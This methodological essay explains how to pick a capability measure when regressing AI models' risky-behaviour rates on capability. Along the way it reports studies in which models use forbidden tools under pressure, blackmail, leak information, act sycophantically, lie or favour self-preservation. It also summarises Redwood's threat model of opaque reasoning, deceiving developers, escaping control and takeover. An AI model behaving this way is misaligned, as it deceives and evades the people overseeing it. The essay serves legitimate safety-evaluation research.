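# Choosing a measure of general capability for regressions of risky AI behaviour

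## The regression and its parts

AI safety researchers often compare many language models to learn whether hazardous behaviour, such as lying, cheating on a test or sabotaging a task, becomes more or less common as models grow more capable. They usually fit a regression, which is a line that passes as close as possible to a set of points on a graph. Each point represents one model. Its height shows how often the model behaves hazardously, and its horizontal position shows the model's general capability. Capability can be measured in several ways, including people's votes, exam-style tests and the amount of computation used in training. The choice of measure can change how steep the line is, and sometimes whether it rises or falls.

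*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) includes one such plot. Each task in this benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) gives a model a job and two tools, either of which is supposed to finish it. The rules forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The other tool is safe, but every call to it returns an error. The model then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages telling it to finish the job, citing deadlines, lost revenue or plans to replace the model. The test ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. Each model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the forbidden tool at any stage, averaged over four domains: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or extending itself). This score is a risky behaviour rate, the share of test episodes in which a model takes a specified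 hazardous action.

Sehwag and colleagues measured capability, plotted on the horizontal axis, by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' anonymous answers. The rating was only weakly correlated with safety, at about +0.10. Safety here means 100 minus the rate, so the correlation with the rate itself is about −0.10. The researchers concluded that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity, a model's inclination to do something as distinct from its ability to do it. Their plot supports that conclusion for capability as measured by LMArena votes, but another capability measure could show a stronger relationship.

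### Slope, correlation, residual and panel

The line has a simple equation:

rate = a + b × capability + residual

The standard method chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. The slope, b, is the change in the rate, in percentage points, that goes with one more unit of capability. Its value depends on the units of the horizontal axis, so a slope per rating point is not comparable with a slope per exam mark until both axes share a scale.

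Correlation has no units. It runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely the points fit a straight line. Pearson's correlation, the common version, is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the capability scores and divided by the standard deviation of the rates. The same slope can therefore go with very different correlations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the ratings have a standard deviation of 50 and the rates one of 20 percentage points. A correlation of −0.10 then goes with a slope of −0.04, so a model rated 100 points higher is predicted to have a rate 4 percentage points lower. If the rates had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points, the same slope would go with a correlation of −0.8. The predicted change is equally small in both cases, but the models lie much closer to the line in the second.

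Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank before correlating. This is appealing here because the same difference in capability can be large on one scale and small on another. Two capability measures that rank the models in the same order have the same rank correlation with any behaviour, though their slopes and Pearson correlations can differ.

A residual is the vertical gap between a model and the regression line. The average rate in PropensityBench was 46.9%, and because the line is nearly flat, it predicts a rate close to that for every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 79.0%, roughly 32 points above the prediction. A model with the 15.8% rate of OpenAI's o4-mini would be about 31 points below it. These gaps are large because the correlation is near zero, which means the rating barely helps to predict which models will use the forbidden tool.

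The panel is the set of models in the analysis, and the line describes only that panel. The points spread widely along the horizontal axis if the panel runs from small, old models to the newest ones, but lie closer together if it contains only leading models. This narrower spread lowers the correlation even if the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same. A fair comparison of two capability measures therefore requires using the same models and the same behaviour for both.

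Analysts also speak of holding capability fixed, which means comparing models mathematically as though they had equal capability scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether pairs of safety scores agree for some reason other than capability. They ranked the models on both safety scores and on a capability measure, fitted each set of safety ranks to the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals to get a partial correlation. Their capability measure averaged two knowledge tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

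The same approach can be used to compare companies. Adding a term for each developer to the equation gives the developer effect, the difference in behaviour between companies' models that remains after capability is held fixed. In Wang and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B have almost identical GPQA scores, 33.3% and 33.2%. On AgentHarm, a test of how much of a harmful multi-step task a model will carry out, their safety scores are 0.81 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is safest. The developers' safety training may not explain the whole gap, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, and two models with the same science knowledge may still differ a good deal in how well they use tools, which holding GPQA fixed does not control for.

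### The candidate measures

Arena ratings, the kind used in the PropensityBench plot, turn votes into a score on the Elo scale used in chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that people prefer one model to the other. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives ratings of 1,224 for GPT-3.5 and 1,314 for a version of GPT-4. By the usual Elo formula, voters would choose GPT-3.5 about 37% of the time. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, since adding 100 to every rating would not change these chances.

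Knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers do not always publish it, so Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) estimated missing values in *Safetywashing* as six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text.

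The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizons, which express a model's capability as a length of task. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Lastly, some scores combine many benchmarks into one number. Ren and colleagues built one from a dozen benchmarks for a single study. The research group Epoch AI maintains another, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two anchors are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The same results that rise in a straight line against the ECI will therefore curve when plotted against the time horizon in hours.

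All of these numbers measure capability indirectly. Votes record which answers people prefer, and those preferences depend on more than ability. MMLU and GPQA leave out tool use and planning, as Wang and colleagues point out about their own capability measure. Compute is an input, which one developer may use better than another. A time horizon depends on which tasks the evaluators chose. The ECI covers more ground than any single test, but Epoch AI warns that it inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks: developers can train towards particular tests, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. Researchers infer general capability from measures like these, and psychologists have been arguing about that kind of inference since the start of the twentieth century.

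### Latent factors

If pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in mathematics, one possible explanation is that something about them helps in both subjects. Researchers call this a latent factor because they can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the correlation between the marks.

The approach descends from an observation in Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He collected the standing of boys at a preparatory school in classics, French, English and mathematics, together with their musical ability and their skill at telling apart two nearly identical tones. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination, to 0.83, between classics and French. The sample was tiny (the main pitch result rests on 22 pupils), but the breadth of the pattern impressed him.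 Pitch discrimination has no obvious connection to classics. He proposed that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

This proposal can be tested. Suppose each test result is the sum of a common factor, weighted by how strongly the test depends on it, and something specific to that test. Then the correlation between two tests equals the product of their weights. So if classics depends on the factor more strongly than English does, classics should correlate more highly than English with every other test, and always by the same ratio. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.24 with French, 1.09 with mathematics, 1.22 with pitch discrimination and 1.24 with music. These ratios are close for such a small school. A factor on which every test in a set depends positively later became known as a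 general factor, or g.

The same reasoning extends to AI models, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes this parallel explicit and finds that benchmark scores are also all positively correlated, so a model that does well in mathematics tends to do well at coding and general knowledge. If scores move together like that, one number can summarise many of them. A combined score is also useful because individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between leading models as these approach full marks, while a score that draws on both easy and hard benchmarks can compare models released years apart.

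Positive correlations between test scores do not prove that a single thing causes them. Krakauer separates a statistical g, which summarises the correlations, from a psychological g, a real capacity that produces them. Spearman's critics accepted the statistical g but denied the psychological one. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations also arise when tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

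AI models can show this pattern for further reasons. Unlike schoolchildren, who are a sample from a natural population, models come from a few companies that design each one to beat the last. Later models are therefore better than early ones at everything, which alone makes scores on any two benchmarks rise together. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers know the benchmarks and work towards them. The effect of time is the most problematic of these for a regression of risky behaviour, because safety training also changes from year to year. An axis that largely tracks release dates will pick up those changes along with any effect of capability.

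### What depends on the choice

Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of capability measure can alter a result, because they changed the measure and kept everything else the same. They compared capability with performance on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell unsafe records of an AI agent's actions from harmless ones. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge performance had a rank correlation of +0.71 with MMLU and +0.49 with GPQA. Squaring these correlations shows that MMLU accounts for about half of the variation in R-Judge ranks and GPQA for about a quarter. When the researchers left out one developer at a time, the MMLU correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 and the GPQA correlation between 0.42 and 0.67, so the gap does not come from a single company's models. R-Judge measures how well models recognise risk, not how often they behave riskily. Still, MMLU and GPQA are very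 similar measures, since both test knowledge, and less similar measures could produce larger differences. Analyses of lying already conflict over whether it is related to capability. *The MASK Benchmark* reports no relation, while *Smarter models lie less* finds positive correlations between honesty and capability.

The most direct use of the slope is forecasting. To predict how often next year's models will misbehave, an analyst guesses their capability and reads the misbehaviour rate off the extended line. If the line slopes upwards against one measure of capability and downwards against another, the gap between the two forecasts widens the further the lines are extended past the last observed model.

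Another use is to judge whether a safety score adds anything to a capability score. Ren and colleagues worried about safetywashing, in which developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. For each safety benchmark, they computed a rank correlation with their combined capability score and, as a check, another with training compute. They read a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark mostly measures capability, and a low one as a sign that it measures something else, which may or may not be worth measuring. A negative correlation means that more capable models are less safe on that test. They single out benchmarks that combine a high correlation with a steep slope. On these, training a bigger model is enough to raise the safety score a great deal. If the slope is shallow, a bigger model gives a developer little improvement to claim, even when the correlation is near-perfect.

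Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, ran a similar test on a single alignment score they derived from 37 behaviours, with the ECI as their measure of capability. In any such test, the variation that capability doesn't explain looks like a separate safety property. Part of it may be capability that the chosen measure missed, so a poor capability measure will make almost any safety benchmark look independent of capability.

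Comparisons between developers have the same problem, because they depend on the residuals. Suppose risky behaviour falls as capability rises, and one company's models do better on knowledge tests than in Arena votes. Plotted against knowledge tests, its models sit further right, where the line predicts lower rates, so their actual rates look bad. Plotted against Arena ratings, they sit further left, where the line predicts higher rates, and the same actual rates may look ordinary or even good.

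## Deciding what the regression is for

A capability measure can work well for one purpose and badly for another, so the best choice depends on what the analyst wants to learn. The analyst may want to forecast, check safety benchmarks, compare developers, or explain a behaviour by finding the particular ability behind it.

### Forecasting a stronger model

A forecaster needs a measure that leaves future models room to score higher than today's best, which rules out benchmarks on which the best models already score near full marks. The forecaster must also be able to predict the measure itself, since nobody yet knows next year's capability scores.

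In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested several measures on past data. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the earlier models and used them to predict the later models' scores. When they used each later model's actual value on the measure, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points for a first principal component (a weighted sum of the other benchmark scores), 8.0 for Arena ratings, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

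A real forecast also has to predict the model's position on the capability measure. The researchers tested this on the best models of each period by predicting the measure from the release date, then the benchmark score from the measure. The error was 8.2 points with the principal component and 9.5 with Arena ratings, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the score directly from the date. When they used compute instead of the date to predict Arena ratings, the error in the score was 19.7, much worse than the 11.9 from compute alone. These two-step results rest on few models, so the exact order may not hold.

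Pimpale and colleagues chose Arena ratings for their actual forecasts because nearly every leading model had a rating, while some lacked benchmark scores. Ratings also have no ceiling, whereas a principal component stops rising once all its benchmarks saturate. But a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in a changing pool.

A measure that predicts test scores well may still predict risky behaviour badly. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that only rises, which suits test scores. The rate of lying, however, could rise as models get better at lying and then fall once developers train against it. Anyone forecasting lying should repeat the analysis with lying rates as the target.

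### Checking whether a safety benchmark measures capability

The example to follow is the 2024 study *Safetywashing* by Ren and colleagues, though its numbers are out of date because its 26 chat models were of the generation of Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, both of which it included. Ren and colleagues standardised the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding, reasoning and mathematics. They used the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variation in those scores, as the capability score. Before correlating it with the safety benchmarks, they reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They give correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means 0.822.

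| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | +82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | +81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | +33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
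| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests of closely related skills. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks in their own study correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called anything below 40% low, and argued that a safety benchmark probably measures capability if it correlates with capability as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another.

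The reason for a high correlation with capability is clear in one case, the Brier score, a common measure of how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right (its calibration). The score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while the calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. Because accuracy is part of the formula, the high correlation did show in this case that the score was measuring capability.

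Most safety benchmarks can't be separated so neatly, and for those the inference is weaker. Two tests of one skill, such as the SAT and ACT, correlate highly, but a high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same skill. Among children of mixed ages, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. ETHICS scores may correlate with capability because recognising a moral consideration takes knowledge and reading skill, as Ren and colleagues suspect, or because the developers with the most compute also did the most safety training.

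The negative correlations are even harder to interpret. WMDP is a knowledge test with an inverted score, so it measures capability as directly as anything in the table. Judged only by the size of its correlation (−66.8%), the sycophancy test measures capability about as much as a typical capability benchmark does. It's more natural to say that sycophancy is a separate behaviour that was more common in the more capable models. Ren and colleagues treat it that way and list it with MACHIAVELLI among the low correlations. But an analyst can't tell from the correlation alone that −67% should be read as a distinct behaviour and +67% as capability.

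The 40% cutoff is also imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent draws from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 40% would be about 1% to 68%. A high correlation, positive or negative, is best treated as a reason to examine what the benchmark's questions require. A stronger test is to give a model more safety training and see whether its safety score changes while its capability stays the same.

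For this purpose, the capability measure should be broad and share no material with the safety benchmark. The two can easily overlap. For example, Ren and colleagues classed Arena ratings as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1% correlation with capability, whereas Sehwag and colleagues used the ratings as their measure of capability.

### Comparing developers

Petrova and Burden scored the conduct of 24 models from 1 to 5. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open models 3.41. Petrova and Burden suggest this is because large companies invest more in alignment training. But closed models also tend to be more capable, so we can't tell from the raw gap which developers train better for safety.

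For the regression to remove the effect of capability, the measure has to capture the abilities that matter on the behavioural test. Safety training should also not affect the measure. If a company's models refuse some of the questions on a capability test, their scores fall and the adjustment compares them with less capable models. The companies' models must also overlap in capability. When one company has only strong models and another only weak ones, the regression has to extrapolate how each company's models would behave at a level where it has none.

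The relationship with capability may also differ between developers. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with higher scores on MMLU and GPQA were less likely to avoid such acts, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The same knowledge score correlated at +0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks. When the researchers widened the panel to 40 models, the correlation with avoiding harmful acts weakened to −0.16. Among models from the same developer, the direction of the relationship varied, and differences between developers remained after adjusting for capability.

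A regression line fitted to all developers' models can misestimate the effect of extra capability within one company. Mistral is a small example in Petrova and Burden's data. Across the full set of models, the more capable ones behaved better, but Mistral's Large 3 scored 2.92, below its Medium 3.1 (3.16) and Small 3.2 (3.05).

### Finding the ability behind a behaviour

A general capability score is often the wrong variable for an analyst who wants to explain risky behaviour. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives three reasons to expect more risk from stronger models, and only some of them concern ability.

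One explanation is that models may become better at opaque reasoning, which they don't write out where people can read it. Redwood thinks this makes a model more likely to end up deceiving its developers and working against them without anyone noticing or training the tendency away. Opaque reasoning should generally improve along with other abilities, but two models with the same ECI could differ greatly in how much they rely on written steps. To test this explanation, an analyst could measure how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and use that score as the horizontal axis.

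Redwood also expects people to use stronger models more, give them wider permissions and check their work less. A benchmark that gives every model the same tools and permissions holds these deployment conditions constant, so the regression will miss this source of risk whichever capability measure the analyst picks.

The remaining reason is that stronger models would be better at causing damage, for example by sabotaging computer security or safety research, escaping their developers' control or seizing power. These acts take particular skills, such as hacking and planning, and a model can gain many points on a science exam without them. The skills also affect how much harm an attempt causes, which is separate from how often the model makes one.

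Redwood's rough estimates of risk measure capability by how much AI systems speed up AI research. Redwood guesses that, without special precautions, systems that triple the pace of research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for systems that speed research up tenfold and 25% for systems that can fully automate it. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, the danger could grow twentyfold between a threefold and a tenfold speed-up while the rate of misbehaviour in tests did not change.

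### Ability and propensity in the outcome

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one, since a model may have a low rate of misbehaviour only because it lacks the ability to misbehave. If a test counts only completed sabotage, the rate is the share of episodes in which the model tries, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. In an invented example, a weak model that tries in 60% of episodes and succeeds in 20% of its attempts has a rate of 12%, while a stronger model that tries in 30% and succeeds in 80% has a rate of 24%. The regression line slopes upwards even though the stronger model attempts sabotage half as often.

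Something like this may have happened in Wang and colleagues' AgentHarm results. The safest of the 18 models they compared, Llama 3.1 8B, also had the second-lowest GPQA score. It did barely better than chance at telling records of unsafe agent actions from records of harmless ones, so it may have botched many harmful tasks it was willing to attempt. AgentHarm records refusals separately but leaves them out of the score. Reporting the refusal rate next to the completion rate would help to show whether a model scored as safe because it refused the tasks or because it failed at them.

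PropensityBench removes much of the influence of ability by supplying simulated tools that do the dangerous work, so the model only has to choose one. Ability still has some effect, because the model has to recognise the harm. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, the rate at which o4-mini chose them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warnings about the consequences stayed the same. A low rate may therefore partly reflect a reaction to alarming tool names.

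Propensity also differs from ability in its mathematics. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, usually gives the chance of success on a question as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance changes near that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so more ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapted the formula for propensities, of which a model can have too much or too little:

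P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of an ideal band. The first curve lowers the chance of success when θ is below the band, and the second lowers it when θ is above. The scaling factor A makes the chance equal 1 in the middle of the band. If u goes to infinity, so that a model can never have too much of the propensity, the formula reduces to the ordinary ability model.

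One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. Both get the question wrong, so a plain failure rate doesn't distinguish between these opposite faults. The same can happen in an honesty test if one model bluffs when it doesn't know the answer and another refuses to answer when it does. Analysts should record the direction of the fault as well as its frequency.

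Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured propensities with deliberately easy questions so that ability would not distort the results. They then tested whether information about propensities improves predictions of which questions a model will get right. On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, adding this information raised its AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models. (AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.) On familiar benchmarks the gain was close to zero. The effect is real but small, and the propensities they measured, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, are very different from sabotage.

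*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check. It studies emergent misalignment, in which extra training on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Such training can also make the model less capable, and a less capable model may give wrong answers that look like dishonesty. The researchers trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following before and after. They flag a result as doubtful if capability falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points and showed the largest rise in misalignment, so part of that rise may be due to lost capability. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much capability but showed only a moderate rise in misalignment.

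Overall, lost ability explained little of the change in behaviour. Among the four behaviours that the researchers scored against a reference answer, the strongest correlation between the change in capability and the change in behaviour was −0.27, for hallucination. The researchers also trained control versions on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate, those four behaviours worsened by 0.261 on average in the misaligned versions and improved by 0.023 in the controls. The two groups' capability changes differed by only 1.5 points. Each version was trained only once, but that difference in capability is far too small to explain the gap in behaviour.

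Their scoring rules would also suit a regression across released models. The rules discard incoherent answers, count refusals of dangerous requests as good conduct, and leave out refusals to answer questions that have a correct answer.

Even a clean rate doesn't show how consistent a model is. One model might commit sabotage in three out of ten runs of every scenario, and another in every run of three scenarios out of ten. Both have a rate of 30%, but only the second does the same thing each time it runs a given scenario. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) predicts that as more capable systems take on harder tasks, their failures will become more incoherent and they will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An analyst can look for this by running each scenario several times and reporting how much the results vary between runs.

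### Pooling behaviours into one rate

Averaging lying, cheating and sabotage into one rate reduces noise, but it is only safe if the behaviours are correlated and change with capability in the same direction.

Petrova and Burden compared 24 models' scores for 37 behaviours and found that about 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. In a principal component analysis of the scores, the first component explained 60.2% of the variation and the next only 7.8%. The resulting general alignment score correlated at 0.72 with the ECI among 19 models, so the more capable models tended to behave better overall.

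Self-preservation was the exception, with a slightly negative weight (−0.113) on the general component. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But on the scale they describe, 5 is always the best conduct, so unless they reversed it for this behaviour, the negative weight means that models that behaved better elsewhere did slightly worse on self-preservation. Either way, the pooled score is almost no use for measuring self-preservation.

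The general component may not be stable, since the study has fewer models than behaviours. The researchers also acknowledge that behaviours may be correlated because developers train against many of them at once. If so, the correlation could break down as soon as a company concentrates on one behaviour and neglects the rest.

Small panels can also make behaviours look opposed when they aren't. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records in R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues have a better case for pooling AgentHarm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they disguised with jailbreaks. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated at +0.72 after adjustment for knowledge, and both measure how readily a model helps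 with harm.

In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, one component also explained most of the variation (77.5%) in eight behaviours across 104 fine-tuned versions. Deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were partly separate from it. The researchers then compared pairs of versions with identical misalignment rates on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the changes in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the largest gap was usually in deception. Fine-tuning caused these changes, and differences between released models may follow another pattern. Still, an analyst would do well to fit a separate line for each behaviour first and pool only those whose slopes agree.

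## Human preference ratings

The ratings in the PropensityBench plot come from LMArena, now called Arena. Visitors write their own prompts and vote for one of two answers or declare a draw. Nobody supplies a correct answer to check the votes against.

### From votes to ratings

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by their results against each other. It assigns each AI model a strength, s, and gives the chance that model A beats model B as

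P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent wins three votes out of four. The Elo scale replaces strengths with their logarithms, so that a rating R equals 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. The formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The multiplier of 400 and the added constant only make the numbers look like chess ratings, and Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic".

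These percentages apply to votes that pick a winner. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a draw also adjusts both models' ratings. If each draw counts as half a win for each model, the 64% is the share of wins plus half the share of draws.

A logistic regression fitted to all the votes at once finds the ratings that make those votes most likely. In the basic version, these are the ratings at which every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The formula can also predict results between two models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. That prediction could be wrong if A beats B on coding prompts, B beats C on poetry and C beats A on medical advice, because one number per model can't represent such a cycle. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel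 and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classifies Arena's leaderboard as assuming a single underlying dimension.

### What a gap and an interval mean

A gap of 100 points implies the same odds anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't always represent the same step in capability. Suppose 80% of prompts are so easy that two models answer them equally well and voters pick at random, while the stronger model wins every vote on the other 20%. It wins 60% of votes overall, a lead of 70 points. Making it even more capable would not widen the lead unless people asked harder questions.

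Only differences between ratings matter, so each calculation can put the zero anywhere. OpenAI's o3 is rated 1,079 in the example output of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboard, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 is rated 1,224 on another version of the scale. An analyst therefore has to take every model's rating from the same leaderboard on the same date.

Each rating has a 95% confidence interval. In the Arena-Rank example, o3's runs from 1,073 to 1,086. Gemini 2.5 Flash is rated 1,061, with an interval from 1,055 to 1,067. The intervals don't overlap, so o3's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead is tiny, because a gap of 18 points means voters would choose o3 over Gemini 2.5 Flash about 52.6% of the time.

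The interval covers only the noise from having a limited number of votes. It doesn't cover the possibility that voters prefer pleasant answers to correct ones, or that their prompts differ from the tasks in a safety test. More votes will narrow the interval without reducing either problem.

Rank correlations need particular care because many neighbouring ranks are close to arbitrary. In the example, the five models directly below o3 all have intervals that overlap with o3's. Arena therefore now publishes a rank spread, the range of positions a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

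### The case for using them

Coverage is the main practical advantage. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. On the first two days of September, it added IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, a very small model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to the same text leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. We would probably learn little about Granite from an exam hard enough to challenge Fable. Arena's ratings also have no ceiling, but this helps only while users ask questions on which a better model gives visibly better answers. Because the prompts are open-ended and keep changing, developers can't simply memorise an answer key.

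There is some evidence that the ratings measure more than how likeable a model's answers are. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) used them as a proxy for general intelligence and compared them with skill at a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The researchers explained the rules to various language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and ran the programs against one another to give each model a separate Elo rating for the game.

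They expected the game rating, E, to depend on the general rating, g, in three stages:

- E = E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

Models with a general rating below g₁ are too weak to play sensibly. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general rating adds α points of game rating. Above g₂, models have found the winning strategy, which is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 whenever possible, and further intelligence can't improve on it. The data followed this flat, rising, flat pattern. No human judged the games, so the general ratings must carry some information about ability at tasks where pleasing people doesn't help.

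The fit was imperfect, especially among the lower-rated models. Engels and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect how well a model matches human preferences rather than how intelligent it is, but they still consider the ratings a reasonable overall measure.

The relationship between capability and risky behaviour may also be nonlinear. If a behaviour requires a minimum level of skill, a straight line fitted to weak models may be flat, while one fitted to slightly stronger models may be steep, even with the same capability measure.

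### When voters' tastes affect both axes

The main objection to Arena ratings is that voters may reward style, agreeableness and willingness to answer. Safety researchers study closely related behaviours, such as sycophancy, which is a form of agreeableness, and compliance with dangerous requests, which requires willingness to answer. A regression can then show a relationship between rating and behaviour because both depend on the same trait.

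In an invented example, four models differ in capability and agreeableness. High capability and high agreeableness each add 100 points to a model's rating, but its sycophancy rate depends only on agreeableness.

| Model | Capability | Agreeableness | Rating | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | 1,000 | 20% |
| B | high | low | 1,100 | 20% |
| C | low | high | 1,100 | 40% |
| D | high | high | 1,200 | 40% |

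The two low-capability models have an average sycophancy rate of 30%, and so do the two high-capability models. But a regression on the ratings gives a slope of 10 percentage points per 100 rating points and a correlation of +0.71. An analyst who treated the rating as a measure of capability would conclude that sycophancy gets worse as models improve.

The same problem can hide a real effect. Suppose high capability does reduce sycophancy, from 40% to 20% in the less agreeable pair and from 60% to 40% in the more agreeable pair. The rates in the table become 40%, 20%, 60% and 40%, and the regression line is exactly flat. We don't know whether this happened in PropensityBench, but it could have, since a model that is eager to please might also give in sooner to urgent messages.

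The false slope is largest when the models being compared are closely matched in capability. If capability accounted for a 400-point difference between the models in the original example and agreeableness for only 40, the false slope would be about 0.5 percentage points per 100 rating points. If each accounted for 40 points, the false slope would be 25 percentage points per 100 rating points. Ratings are therefore safer for comparing small, old models with the newest ones than for comparing this year's leading models with one another.

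In July 2026 Arena published a large check on factual accuracy, which found that the models people preferred were only slightly more accurate. An automated system extracted more than 2 million claims from models' answers, and search agents estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Arena notes that a refusal contains no false claims but does badly in votes, and that a long answer full of facts can win while introducing errors.

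When Arena gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Adjusting for Arena ratings in a comparison of developers could therefore affect each company differently, depending on how much its models' ratings reflect accuracy.

Ratings could be weakly linked to accuracy and still track capability, because an accurate model can be unhelpful and a capable one can make careless errors. In Ren and colleagues' older panel, ratings correlated about as closely with training compute (61.5%) as with the benchmark composite (62%). Ratings and the composite therefore shared a little under 40% of the variation in ranks. The rest could come from voters' tastes, noise, or abilities that the composite missed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that preference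 leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, which seems too strong given the counting game.

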